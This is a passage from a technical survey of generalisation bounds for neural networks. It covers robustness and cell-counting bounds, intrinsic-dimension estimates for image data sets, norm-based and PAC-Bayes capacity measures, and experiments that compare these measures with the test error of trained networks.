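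The experiments are less convincing. Kawaguchi and colleagues divide MNIST and other image sets into cells of width 0.1 and find that T is far smaller than K. This is guaranteed for MNIST, where K is 10^784 and T cannot exceed the number of training images. The relevant comparison is between T·log K and m. With log(2K/δ) at about 1,809 and m = 60,000, the added terms stay below 1 only if all the training images fit into three cells. Two images share a cell only if each of their 784 pixels falls in the same tenth of the brightness range, which will rarely happen with handwritten digits.

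Larger cells make K smaller. Another experiment projects the images onto three random directions and uses 100 cells, of which the data occupy fewer than 30. With T = 30, the new terms add up to 16 percentage points, while Xu and Mannor's √K term is only 5 points for the same cells. Larger cells also contain images that differ a lot, so ε increases. The experiments compare K with T and leave ε out, since it is the same in both bounds.

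The cells can also be built from unlabelled images, because the division only has to be independent of the labelled training data. This puts the cells where the data are and keeps K in the thousands, but most of the training examples still have to fall into a few cells.

### Averaging the robustness over cells

The term ε is a worst case over all occupied cells. If the loss counts errors, a single cell with one correctly classified training example and one possible input that is misclassified gives ε = 1. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, show that when the classes overlap, this makes the earlier bounds vacuous even for the best possible classifier, however many examples there are.

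They replace ε by an average over the occupied cells, weighted by the number of training examples in each, so a few cells with large values add little to the bound. In one version, each cell contributes its largest difference in loss. In another, it contributes the average difference. In a third, the expected loss in each cell replaces both the training loss and ε.

They computed these bounds for 20 image classifiers trained on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, using 10,000 cells. The older bound was between 1.34 and 1.53, and using the largest difference per cell gave nearly the same values. Using the average difference gave 0.55 to 0.92, and using the expected loss gave 0.44 to 0.63. The test errors were between 0.16 and 0.30.

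These numbers are below 1 for networks with up to 144 million parameters, but they aren't guarantees from the training data. The loss on new inputs in each cell is unknown, so Than and colleagues estimated it with 50,000 validation images. With 50,000 images that the learner did not use, we can just count the errors on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on these images is within 0.7 percentage points of the true error with probability 99%.

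### Choosing the scale from the data

All these bounds depend on a scale, the distance within which labels should agree. A larger distance gives fewer cells but more errors near the boundary. The first section handled this trade-off by fixing a list of possible distances in advance. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (Pour and Ben-David, 2025) gives a learner that needs no such list.

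Their learner trains predictors on subsets of the training data at every scale, tests each one on the examples left out, and picks the one with the best bound. Searching over scales adds little to the bound because m examples have at most m(m − 1)/2 pairwise distances. Two scales with no such distance between them impose the same restrictions on the sample, so there are at most about m² distinct scales, and the bound depends only on the logarithm of this number. Searching the subsets takes a lot of computation, so the result is valuable for what it proves about sample size.

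An r-net of the inputs is a set of points more than r apart such that every input is within r of one of them. If N(r) now denotes the size of the largest r-net, the test error is at most the minimum over r of

E(r) + C·√( (N(r)·log² m + log(1/δ)) / m ),

where C is an unspecified constant. E(r) is the lowest error of any rule that never gives different labels to two inputs within r of each other. The rule may abstain, but each abstention counts as an error.

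Pour and Ben-David compare this bound with an older one by Bartlett, which uses the fat-shattering dimension at margin γ/32. For Lipschitz functions, that smaller margin multiplies the count by 32^dim. The r-net avoids this factor, which is about 4 × 10^19 for dim = 13.

The remaining count is still exponential in the dimension. The bound on it is (L·D/γ)^(dim+1), which is 10^14 for L·D/γ = 10 and dim = 13. This formula also ignores rounding, and gives 8 for the nine satellites above. A better proof cannot remove the exponential growth, because the grid argument of the previous section works for any N points of the data region that are 2γ/L apart. Every learner with fewer than N/2 examples therefore has an expected error of at least 25% for some labelling of those points.

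### Measured dimensions of image data

Whether this approach helps in practice depends on how small the dimension of real data is. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this dimension from the distances between neighbouring images. On an evenly filled set of dimension dim, the number of points within distance t of a given point grows like t^dim, so if doubling the distance quadruples the number of points, the dimension is about 2. The estimate at one image is the reciprocal of the average of log(Tₙ/Tⱼ) over j = 1, …, n − 1, where Tⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour. For a whole data set, they averaged these logarithms over all images before taking the reciprocal.

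The table shows the rate m^(−1/dim) computed from their estimates, for n between 3 and 20. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Data set | Numbers per image | Training images m | Estimated dimension | m^(−1/dim) | Factor in m that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 60,000 | 7 to 13 | 0.21 to 0.43 | 128 to 8,192 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 50,000 | 13 to 26 | 0.44 to 0.66 | 8,192 to 67 million |
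| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1.28 million | 26 to 43 | 0.58 to 0.72 | 67 million to 9 × 10^12 |

For MNIST this is a clear improvement on the 0.986 from d = 784. But at dimension 13 the factor is still 0.43, and we have to multiply it by L·D/γ, which is at least 2, and by a constant. With a constant of 1 and L·D/γ = 10, a gap of 5 percentage points requires (10/0.05)^dim examples, which is about 10^16 for dimension 7 and 8 × 10^29 for dimension 13.

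Pope and colleagues also tested whether the dimension of the data affects learning. They used a generative network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture of a dog, and fixed some of these numbers to lower the dimension of the data. A classifier that had to tell two breeds apart needed more examples when more of the numbers could vary. Enlarging the pictures from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels made little difference. So the dimension of the data is the better quantity to use in a bound, even though the resulting bound is too large. The pattern was weaker on real photographs, and they conclude that other features of the data matter too.

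### Why an estimated dimension is not a guarantee

The estimates depend heavily on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to the same 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1. Six gave values between 7.9 and 13, and the other two gave 15 and 85. For CIFAR-10 pictures of birds, the variants in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) give estimates from 16 to 34. According to the same paper, recent estimators based on diffusion models give much larger values than older ones. At m = 50,000, the rate is 0.51 for dimension 16 and 0.73 for dimension 34.

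Dimension estimates also depend on the scale. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), the estimate for the digit 1 rises from 8 to 13 as the neighbourhoods become smaller. *eDCF* (Gupta, Nagarsekar and Shah, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which noise raises the estimates at very fine scales and they settle at lower values at coarser ones.

Real data lie near a low-dimensional set at best, not exactly on it. Suppose scanner noise shifts each pixel of our grey images by up to 0.05 in either direction. Under the maximum distance, a small enough ball then extends in all 784 directions, so the doubling dimension rises from 1 to at least 784. Yet ten balls of radius 0.1 still cover all the images, compared with five without noise. Xu and Mannor's bound uses the number of balls at a single radius, so it tolerates noise that is small compared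 with γ/L. The same noise can make the formula (L·D/γ)^dim much larger, because the doubling dimension is a worst case over all radii.

High dimensions are also hard to detect. When Pope and colleagues let all 128 inputs of their generative network vary, the estimates from 10,000 pictures levelled off at about 32. The true dimension could be below 128, because the network may not use all its inputs, but the estimates also stayed below 200 when they added noise with 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10. In 30 dimensions, halving the radius of a ball removes all but about one in a billion of its points. A sample of realistic size therefore contains almost no information about the smaller ball, so the estimates for ImageNet may be far too low.

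Even a correct dimension does not determine the number of balls. At small radii, the line of grey images and the winding curve are both one-dimensional, but the curve is 28 times as long and takes about 28 times as many balls. The estimators also assume that the data fill each neighbourhood evenly, and they average over the sample, while a cover has to include nearly everything that can occur. An estimate of 13 for MNIST is therefore not enough to apply a theorem that assumes dimension 13. The number of occupied cells does lead to a valid guarantee, because Kawaguchi and colleagues' theorem lets us count them on the training data. But for cells of width 0.1, their bound contains the factor of about 1,809 that makes it vacuous on MNIST.

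## Using the size of the weights as well as the Lipschitz constant

Replacing the input dimension by the dimension of the data makes the exponent smaller, but the bound still grows exponentially. The other way to improve the bound is to use a smaller class of functions. Many classes with the same Lipschitz constant are far smaller than the class of all Lipschitz functions, and for some of them the rate does not depend on the dimension.

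### Linear functions

The simplest such class consists of the functions f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, where the weight vector w has length at most B and the inputs have length at most R. The Lipschitz constant of f is the length of w, so every function in the class has L ≤ B.

For given random signs σᵢ, the best w points in the direction of Σσᵢxᵢ, so

R(F) = (B/m) · E|Σσᵢxᵢ|.

Squaring the length of the sum gives Σ|xᵢ|² plus cross terms σᵢσⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩. The cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent. The average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, which is at most R√m. Therefore

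R(F) ≤ BR/√m.

The complexity term 2BR/(γ√m) does not depend on the dimension d, whereas the class of all functions with L ≤ B has the rate m^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3. With BR/γ = 10, the term falls to 0.05 at m = 160,000. For all Lipschitz functions on the ten-dimensional cube under the maximum distance, with L·D/γ = 10, the lower bound was 4 × 10^19 examples.

The same calculation limits how many inputs linear functions can label arbitrarily. Suppose the class can give n inputs any labels yᵢ with margin γ. Adding the n conditions yᵢ·⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ γ gives nγ ≤ B·|Σyᵢxᵢ|. Some choice of labels makes |Σyᵢxᵢ| at most R√n, so n ≤ (BR/γ)². For MNIST-sized images with B = 1 and γ = 3, this bound is 87. The class of all functions with L = 1 can label about 10^43 such images in every possible way with the same margin.

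A Lipschitz function can take almost unrelated values at inputs that are far apart. But the weights of a linear function affect its score at every input, so the same weights, with size at most B, have to fit all the labels. In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) use the linear bound as a model for a good bound for neural networks.

### Weighted sums of distances

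Linear boundaries are too simple for many problems. Von Luxburg and Bousquet's weighted sums of distances, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ·ρ(pⱼ, x) with Σⱼ|aⱼ| ≤ A, are more flexible, but only A times as complex as the single distance functions. For fixed signs σᵢ, let Sⱼ = Σᵢ σᵢρ(pⱼ, xᵢ). Then Σⱼ aⱼSⱼ is at most A times the largest |Sⱼ|, and it can reach this bound with all the weight on one distance function.

As noted earlier, log B(u) then replaces B(u) in the entropy integral. On the unit cube under the maximum distance, log B(u) is d·log⌈1/(2u)⌉. This grows so slowly as u goes to zero that the integral stays finite. Working out the constants for d ≥ 3 gives a complexity of at most about

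6A·√(d/m).

The dimension now affects only the constant factor in the bound. For d = 784 and A = 1, the bound is 0.70 with m = 60,000 images and 0.07 with 6 million. For the class of all functions with L = 1, when inputs are uniformly distributed, the matching argument gives a complexity of at least 0.246 with 60,000 images and at least 0.244 with 6 million.

The drawback is that A can be much larger than L. On the number line, a sum of distances has a corner at each point pⱼ, where its slope changes by 2aⱼ. A zigzag with slopes of +1 and −1 and 100 corners has L = 1, but it needs a weight of size 1 at every corner, so A is at least 100. L limits only how steep the function is. Fitting random labels takes many bends, and A limits the total amount of bending, so A is the better measure of how much a function of this kind can fit.

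The theorem also covers sums of other functions of the distance. Von Luxburg and Bousquet mention the bumps exp(−ρ²/σ²) with σ ≥ 1, but these violate the theorem's condition that their Lipschitz constants stay above some positive number, so σ also needs an upper limit.

### The Lipschitz constant of a network

A network with k layers computes

f(x) = Wₖ φ( Wₖ₋₁ φ( … φ(W₁x) … ) ),

where the Wᵢ are matrices of weights and φ, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative values by zero. The width h is the largest number of units in any layer. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the most that W can stretch a vector. The first matrix therefore multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most ‖W₁‖₂, φ never increases a distance, and so on through the layers. This gives

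L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖Wₖ‖₂.

Neyshabur and colleagues use this inequality to ask how norm-based bounds work. These generalisation bounds depend on the norms of the weight matrices rather than their number of entries. Since limiting the norms also limits L, the bounds might just be Lipschitz bounds in another form.

To test this, they insert the product of spectral norms into the capacity of Lipschitz functions, which gives

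(‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖Wₖ‖₂ / γ)^d.

For three layers with spectral norm 2, a margin of γ = 1 and d = 784, the capacity is 8^784, or about 10^708. A fourth such layer multiplies it by about 10^236. The capacity is exponential in the input dimension and, for spectral norms above 1, in the number of layers. Counting cells, as Xu and Mannor do, leads to the same growth. In the norm-based bounds, the norms are only squared, and d is not an exponent. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that these bounds are "not merely a consequence of bounding the Lipschitz constant".

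This argument compares two upper bounds, and one of them could be large only because its proof is loose. The conclusion also needs a lower bound, showing that no better guarantee follows from L alone. Neyshabur and colleagues do not give one here, but the lower bounds that hold for every learner provide it. For d = 784, learning can take an infeasible number of examples even when L·D/γ is only 4. So the conclusion is correct, and the linear functions already illustrate it for a single layer.

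The figure of 10^708 needs two qualifications. First, the product of spectral norms can be much larger than the true L. If the first matrix keeps only the first coordinate and the second matrix uses only the second coordinate, the product of the norms is 1, but the network always outputs 0, so L is 0. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) is therefore imprecise in calling the product of squared spectral norms the global Lipschitz constant, because that product is the square of an upper bound on the constant.

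The second qualification is that Neyshabur and colleagues drop the diameter as if it were a harmless factor. It belongs inside the power, where it contributes 28^784 and raises the capacity of our example to 224^784, or more than 10^1842. They also drop the size of the inputs from the norm-based bounds, but that is only a factor of R² = 784, so restoring both terms strengthens their argument.

### Four measures for one network

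The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. Neyshabur and colleagues compare four measures, two of which use the spectral and Frobenius norms. The other two use the product of the weights along each path from an input coordinate through one unit in each layer to an output.

The table gives the measures for a network with 784 inputs, three layers of 100 units, ‖Wᵢ‖₂ = 2, ‖Wᵢ‖_F = 4 and γ = 1. These norms don't determine the path measures, so for those I also assume that all weights within a matrix have the same absolute value. Layer i has hᵢ units.

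| Measure | Capacity, without input terms | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | (1/γ²) · Π 4‖Wᵢ‖_F² | 64³ ≈ 262,000 |
| ℓ₂-path norm | (1/γ²) · Σ over paths of Π 4hᵢ·(weight)² | 26 million |
| Spectral norm | (1/γ²) · Π hᵢ‖Wᵢ‖₂² | 400³ = 64 million |
| ℓ₁-path norm | (1/γ²) · (Σ over paths of Π 2·\|weight\|)² | 2 × 10^10 |

All four are far smaller than 10^708. The spectral measure follows from the Frobenius one because ‖W‖_F² is at most h·‖W‖₂². Neyshabur and colleagues leave open whether the factor of h per layer in the spectral measure is necessary. Later proofs reduced the factors of h from one per layer to one in total.

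### Peeling off one layer at a time

The Frobenius measure comes from Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*. For networks with one output, their theorem gives

R(F) ≤ 2^(k−1) · R · Π‖Wᵢ‖_F / √m.

The proof removes one layer at a time. Each layer has a fixed limit on the sum of its squared weights, and the network matches random signs best when one unit's weights reach that limit on their own, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of units. Removing φ at each step multiplies the bound by 2, and after k − 1 steps only the linear case is left.

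The bound is independent of the width only for suitable norms. Suppose we limit the length of each unit's incoming weight vector instead of the Frobenius norm of each layer's weight matrix. We can replace a unit by 10,000 copies and let a new unit average them. The output stays the same, but the averaging unit has 10,000 weights of 1/10,000, so its weight vector has length 1/100. With enough copies, a network of three or more layers can fit any labels with arbitrarily small norms. Limiting the Frobenius norm prevents this, because the copies increase the norm of their layer by a factor of 100.

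The product over layers is harder to avoid. A two-layer network can fit any labels on the corners of a cube by using one unit per corner, with a constant input that keeps the unit at zero on every other corner. In ten dimensions, fitting the 1,024 corners with margin 1 takes a product of Frobenius norms of about 9,800. A deeper network can reach this product with a small norm in each layer, since multiplying one matrix by a positive number and dividing another by it leaves the function unchanged. Fourteen layers with Frobenius norm 2 have a product of 16,384, which is enough. So if we limit only the norm of each layer, the capacity can grow exponentially with depth.

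The additional factor 2^(k−1) is avoidable. Golowich and colleagues apply the exponential function before peeling and the logarithm afterwards. The factors of 2 then multiply inside the logarithm, where 2^k contributes only k·log 2. After optimising a free parameter, they obtain

R(F) ≤ R · ( √(2k·log 2) + 1 ) · Π‖Wᵢ‖_F / √m.

For our network with a single output, this is 5,446/√m. At MNIST's sample size of m = 60,000, the complexity term 2R(F)/γ is about 44, so the bound is vacuous. For all functions with L = 8 and uniformly random images, the corresponding term is at least 53, so that class gives no useful guarantee either. With 47 billion examples, the network's term falls to 0.05, but the term for all functions with L = 8 is still above 50.

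Counting parameters gives a tighter bound for this small network. Its three matrices have 98,400 entries, and the parameter-counting capacity is about k times that number, or 295,000, up to logarithms. The Frobenius capacity from the formula above is 30 million, including the input term. If we widen every layer to 10,000 units without changing the norms, the parameter-counting capacity rises to about 620 million and the Frobenius capacity stays at 30 million. Norm-based bounds are therefore useful for wide networks whose norms stay small.

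Golowich and colleagues also prove a bound in which the depth does not appear. If the product of Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of spectral norms, at least one of the early matrices must be close to rank one. The output of a rank-one matrix is determined by a single number, so everything after it is a Lipschitz function of one variable. Such functions have the rate 1/√m, as we saw for d = 1, so the later layers add little complexity. The resulting bound shrinks only like m^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. For m = 60,000, this improves on the factor √(k/m) only for networks with more than about 245 layers. The bound still contains the product of norms, and Golowich and colleagues warn that assuming this product stays constant is restrictive in practice.

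### Approximating the weights instead of the inputs

A product of Frobenius norms is expensive even when no matrix stretches anything. A matrix with r singular values of 1 has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √r, so k such layers contribute a factor of r^k to the capacity. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, multiply only the spectral norms and add up the rest. Their complexity measure is

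Π‖Wᵢ‖₂ · ( Σ ( sᵢ / ‖Wᵢ‖₂ )^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where sᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors in layer i. The bound on the gap is this measure times R/(γ√m), up to constants and logarithms.

The proof covers the weight matrices one layer at a time, starting with the first. Maurey's lemma shows that an average of a few simple matrices can approximate Wᵢ well on the training data. The number needed depends on sᵢ, and the dimensions of Wᵢ enter the bound only through a logarithm. The later layers multiply the approximation error in layer i by at most the product of their spectral norms. Choosing the errors so that their total stays small gives a covering number for the whole network, and the entropy integral turns this into an error bound.

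Here d is no longer an exponent because, unlike the proof that counts all Lipschitz functions, this one never covers the input space. The product of spectral norms measures how much an error in the weights can grow by the time it reaches the output.

We can also measure each matrix by its distance from a reference matrix fixed before training, such as its initial value. Then sᵢ measures only this difference, and the bound improves if training moves the weights very little. The product still uses the spectral norms of the full matrices.

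Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reach a similar bound without covering numbers. PAC-Bayes theorems concern randomised classifiers. We add random noise to the trained weights and compare the resulting distribution with a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. If the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 with probability at least ½, then with probability at least 1 − δ

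test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + 4·√( (KL + log(6m/δ)) / (m − 1) ).

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a prior centred at zero, KL is at most Σ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/(2σ²). More noise makes the bound smaller, so the question is how much noise the margin allows. If Uᵢ is the noise in layer i and ‖Uᵢ‖₂ is at most ‖Wᵢ‖₂/k, the output changes by at most

e · R · Π‖Wᵢ‖₂ · Σ ‖Uᵢ‖₂/‖Wᵢ‖₂.

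Each layer adds its own error and stretches the errors from earlier layers, and the factor e bounds (1 + 1/k)^k. A Gaussian noise matrix with h rows and columns has a spectral norm of only about σ√h, up to logarithms, although its Frobenius norm is about σh. The network therefore tolerates a fair amount of noise. Inserting the largest permitted σ gives a capacity of

(R²/γ²) · k²h · Π‖Wᵢ‖₂² · Σ ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖₂²,

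up to constants and logarithms.

The width h has to include the input dimension, because the first matrix has one column per input coordinate. The dimension therefore returns as a factor of 784 for our network, which matters far less than an exponent of 784 would. Without R², constants and logarithms, the PAC-Bayes capacity is 5.4 million, while Bartlett and colleagues' capacity is between 28,000 and 690,000, depending on how evenly the weights are spread over the units. According to both papers, Bartlett and colleagues' revised bound is never worse, apart from such factors. The constants also matter, because with those in the PAC-Bayes proof, bounding our network's gap by 5 percentage points takes about 2 × 10^17 examples.

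The advantage over the Frobenius product grows with depth. For ten layers with the same norms, Golowich and colleagues' first bound gives a capacity of about 2 × 10^13, while Bartlett and colleagues' gives between 2 × 10^10 and 4 × 10^11. The next table shows how the complexity (the square root of the capacity) depends on network size when the norms stay fixed.

| Bound | Norm multiplied over layers | Explicit width | Explicit depth |
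|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues, peeling | Frobenius | none | 2^(k−1) |
| Golowich and colleagues | Frobenius | none | √k, or none at the rate m^(−1/4) |
| Bartlett and colleagues | spectral | logarithmic | k^(3/2) |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | spectral | √h | k^(3/2) |

A factor of k^(3/2) grows more slowly than 2^(k−1), but even if the product of spectral norms is 1, it makes the bound vacuous at k = m^(1/3), which is 39 layers for 60,000 examples.

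### What the spectral norm leaves out

Bartlett and colleagues show that some dependence on the product of spectral norms is unavoidable. If this product can be as large as P, the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times P·√(Σ|xᵢ|²)/m. (Their printed formula omits the division by m.) Golowich and colleagues add a factor of √h to the lower bound for networks with limited spectral norms, so the spectral norm alone cannot give a bound that is independent of width. For more than one layer, however, their construction uses an unusual activation function that mixes the units.

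These lower bounds mostly reflect the scale of the scores. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, point out that even networks with one input and one unit per layer, a very simple class, have a complexity proportional to the product of their norms, because their outputs can be that large. The lower bounds therefore don't settle what happens when the spectral norms are close to 1 or the loss is bounded, as the ramp loss is.

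*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proves that limiting the Frobenius norm of the first layer and only the spectral norms of the others is enough to make the bound independent of width. But a bound that doesn't depend on size can require a very large number of examples. For linear predictors with several outputs and Frobenius norm at most B, the same paper shows that the number of examples needed for accuracy ε, whatever the size of the matrix, is about 2^(B²/ε²), up to logarithms in the exponent. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 2^100, or about 10^30.

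### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent bounds combine norms with parameter counting. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, use the observation that trained weight matrices often have approximately low rank. A matrix of rank r with h rows and columns has only about 2hr free parameters, so their capacity for exactly low-rank matrices is about

k · Σ rᵢ·(hᵢ + hᵢ₋₁),

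where h₀ = d and the norms appear only in logarithms. If each matrix in our network has four singular values of 2 and no others, its norms are as before and the capacity is about 15,400. Parameter counting gave 295,000. With 60,000 examples, √(15,400/60,000) is 0.51, but this leaves out constants and logarithms that could easily make the bound vacuous.

In practice, weight matrices have many small singular values rather than zero ones. Ledent and colleagues therefore divide each singular value by the spectral norm, raise it to a power p, and use the sum of the results in place of the rank. With a small p, this sum is close to the rank, and with a larger p, the bound depends more on the norms. At p = ½, the product of R/γ and the spectral norms enters the capacity with the power 0.4 instead of 2. For our network, this factor is 224^0.4, or about 9, instead of 224², or about 50,000. However,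 the power of the width rises from 1 to 1.2. The bound holds for all p at once, so we can choose the best p for each layer after training.

Nong and Ledent do the same for the individual weights. They split each matrix into a few large entries, which they count, and many small ones, which they control through norms. When most weights are exactly zero, the capacity is about k times the number of non-zero weights. Neither approach is always better. A diagonal matrix with 1,000 rows has 1,000 non-zero entries but full rank, so the rank-based capacity is of order a million. For a rank-one matrix of the same size without zeros, the rank-based capacity is the smaller of the two. Nong and Ledent say that their bounds remain vacuous for deep networks of realistic size.

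Other papers improve the dependence on depth or width for particular architectures. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) defines classes of deep networks whose complexity has an explicit depth factor of at most about √k or k, depending on the activation function. For transformers, *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) reduces the dependence on depth, though in some cases the factor for the width is larger. For shallow networks, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives a path-norm bound that depends only logarithmically on the width. Its complexity estimate matches a lower bound up to a constant, and its error bounds can be below 1 even for networks with many more parameters than examples.

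Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, remove the product of norms. Up to constants, logarithms and some simplifications, their bound on the gap is

√( (1/m) · Σ (hᵢ + hᵢ₋₁)·eᵢ ),

where eᵢ is the effective dimension of the inputs to layer i, roughly the number of directions in which they vary noticeably. If this number is 13 in every layer of our network, the sum is about 16,700. In the bounds of the previous section, a data dimension of 13 was an exponent, whereas here it is only a factor.

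The two dimensions can differ greatly, however. The winding curve of images that turns one pixel white after another has dimension 1, but it runs along all 784 axes, so its effective dimension can be in the hundreds. The bound is small only if the network's layers compress the data into few directions. In Li and Xu's unconditional theorem, the effective dimension also depends partly on the unknown distribution of new inputs. To compute it from the training data alone, Li and Xu have to assume that the directions found in that data represent new data well enough, and they leave open when this assumption holds.

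## Checking norm-based measures against trained networks

We can check whether a norm-based bound is below 1 for trained networks, and whether it is lower for those that do better on new data. A bound can pass one test and fail the other. The Lipschitz capacity (L/γ)^d is astronomically large for images, but it orders networks exactly as L/γ does, and that order could be right. A bound that adds 30 percentage points to every training error is below 1 for any network with training error below 70%, but it predicts the same gap between training and test error for all of them.

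Neyshabur and colleagues test only whether the measures rank networks in the right order. They call their capacity measures a "very crude yardstick" for studying trends because the measures leave out constants and the size of the inputs.

### Making networks comparable

Every network is trained until it makes no errors on the training data. The generalisation gap then equals the test error, so a measure that accounts for generalisation should be smaller for networks with a lower test error.

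Next, they divide the norms by the margin. An experiment by Béthune and colleagues illustrates why. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST, and the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while its accuracy on held-out digits stayed at about 99%. The network would seem to have become far more complex if judged by its norm alone.

Neyshabur and colleagues set γ so that 5% of the training examples have margins smaller than γ. They found similar results for any share between 0.1% and 10%.

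They also drop the factors that depend only on the depth or the number of units. This doesn't affect the ranking of networks of the same shape, but it can change the ranking when the width varies.

### True and random labels

The first experiment uses VGG networks, a standard type of convolutional network, trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. A network has to memorise each random label separately, so the capacity it needs should grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples. With true labels, a network that has found the pattern needs little extra capacity to fit more images.

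All four norm measures were higher for random labels, and the difference widened as the training set grew, most clearly for the Frobenius norm and the ℓ₂-path norm.

This test is easy because the networks it compares differ so much. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, warn that random labels change the data set artificially, so the conclusions may not hold for ordinary training. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) also describes the 2017 study as primarily qualitative.

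But sharpness, the largest increase in training error that small changes to the weights can cause, fails the test for smaller networks. Those trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true labels, when they should have been sharper. Sharpness also depends on the scale of the weights, so rescaling a network can change its sharpness without changing any prediction.

Neyshabur and colleagues therefore combine sharpness with a norm. They add Gaussian noise to the weights, as in the PAC-Bayes bound from the previous section, and bound the test error of the noisy network by the sum of the training error, the expected sharpness (the average increase in training error due to the noise) and a term that grows with the norm of the weights. More noise reduces the norm term but increases the sharpness, so neither quantity is enough alone. In their experiments, with the expected sharpness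 fixed at 0.05, the networks trained on random labels had larger norms than those trained on true labels.

### One training set, many networks

The second experiment holds the training set fixed at 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Neyshabur and colleagues add a "confusion set" of randomly labelled images and vary its size to get networks that all reach zero error on the 10,000 true examples but differ in test error. Both the test error and the norms rise with the size of the confusion set. Sharpness alone again predicts test error poorly, while sharpness and norm combined predict it better.

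However, each random label added to the confusion set makes the network worse on new images and also gives it one more example to fit. The experiment shows that the norms change with this extra fitting, but not that they could distinguish between two networks that had fitted the same examples.

### Widening the network

The third experiment is a harder test because it involves no random labels. Neyshabur and colleagues train two-layer networks of different widths on MNIST. A network with 32 hidden units can fit the training data, but wider networks do better on new digits. Nothing in the training objective favours simple solutions, so the optimisation method must be selecting good ones. A sensible measure should therefore keep falling as the width grows beyond 32 units.

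All the measures fall up to 128 units. Beyond that, the Frobenius norm and the ℓ₁-path norm rise while the test error does not. The ℓ₂-path norm and the spectral measure also fail once the number of units is included. The plot omits this factor of the capacity, so the ℓ₂-path norm looks better there. From 128 to 1,024 units, the factor grows eightfold, so the rest of the capacity would have to shrink to an eighth to keep the total constant.

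The spectral norms also rise somewhat beyond 512 units. The Lipschitz capacity, which is already vacuous, increases with them, so it also ranks these networks in the wrong order. The combination of sharpness and norm stops working at 128 units. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that the measures they examined "are not sufficient to explain all the generalization phenomenon" in neural networks.

### Random labels with a Lipschitz constant of 1

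Norms only give an upper bound on L, so these experiments don't show how a network behaves when we fix L itself. Béthune and colleagues build networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. One of them, a small network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels. Its accuracy on new images was 1%, the same as guessing among 100 classes.

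Rescaling the scores can give any network a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 without changing its predictions, so a bound on L limits what a network can fit only if we also require a certain margin.

The margins in this experiment were small but not negligible. Trained with a loss that rewards large margins, the network fitted 99.8% of the random labels. No change of Euclidean length up to 0.14 could alter the prediction for 91% of the training images, and at length 0.28 this share was 19%. The diameter of the input space is about 55, so 0.14 is roughly 1/400 of it. In principle the margins could be much larger, since, as we saw, a Lipschitz function can fit random labels on random black-and-white images with L·D/γ = 3.5.

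Béthune and colleagues also show how to control the generalisation gap through the loss. Cross-entropy loss has a temperature, which multiplies the scores before the loss is computed. Training with L = 1 and temperature 8 is equivalent to training with L = 8 and temperature 1. The table shows accuracy on new images for a convolutional network with L = 1 and 1.6 million parameters, trained on different amounts of CIFAR-10.

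| Temperature | 1,000 training images | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33.8% | 38.7% | 40.6% |
| 1 | 38.5% | 47.8% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 37.6% | 50.5% | 62.1% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 49.1% | 62.8% |

At low temperatures, the gap between training and test accuracy is small and closes with few examples. It is larger at high temperatures and takes more data to close. This agrees with the theory, in which a larger L/γ requires more examples. But with 50,000 images, the network with the smallest gap is the least accurate, because it doesn't fit the training data well either. So a measure that ranks networks correctly by their gap can rank them wrongly by their test error, unless they all have the same training error.

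### Ten thousand networks

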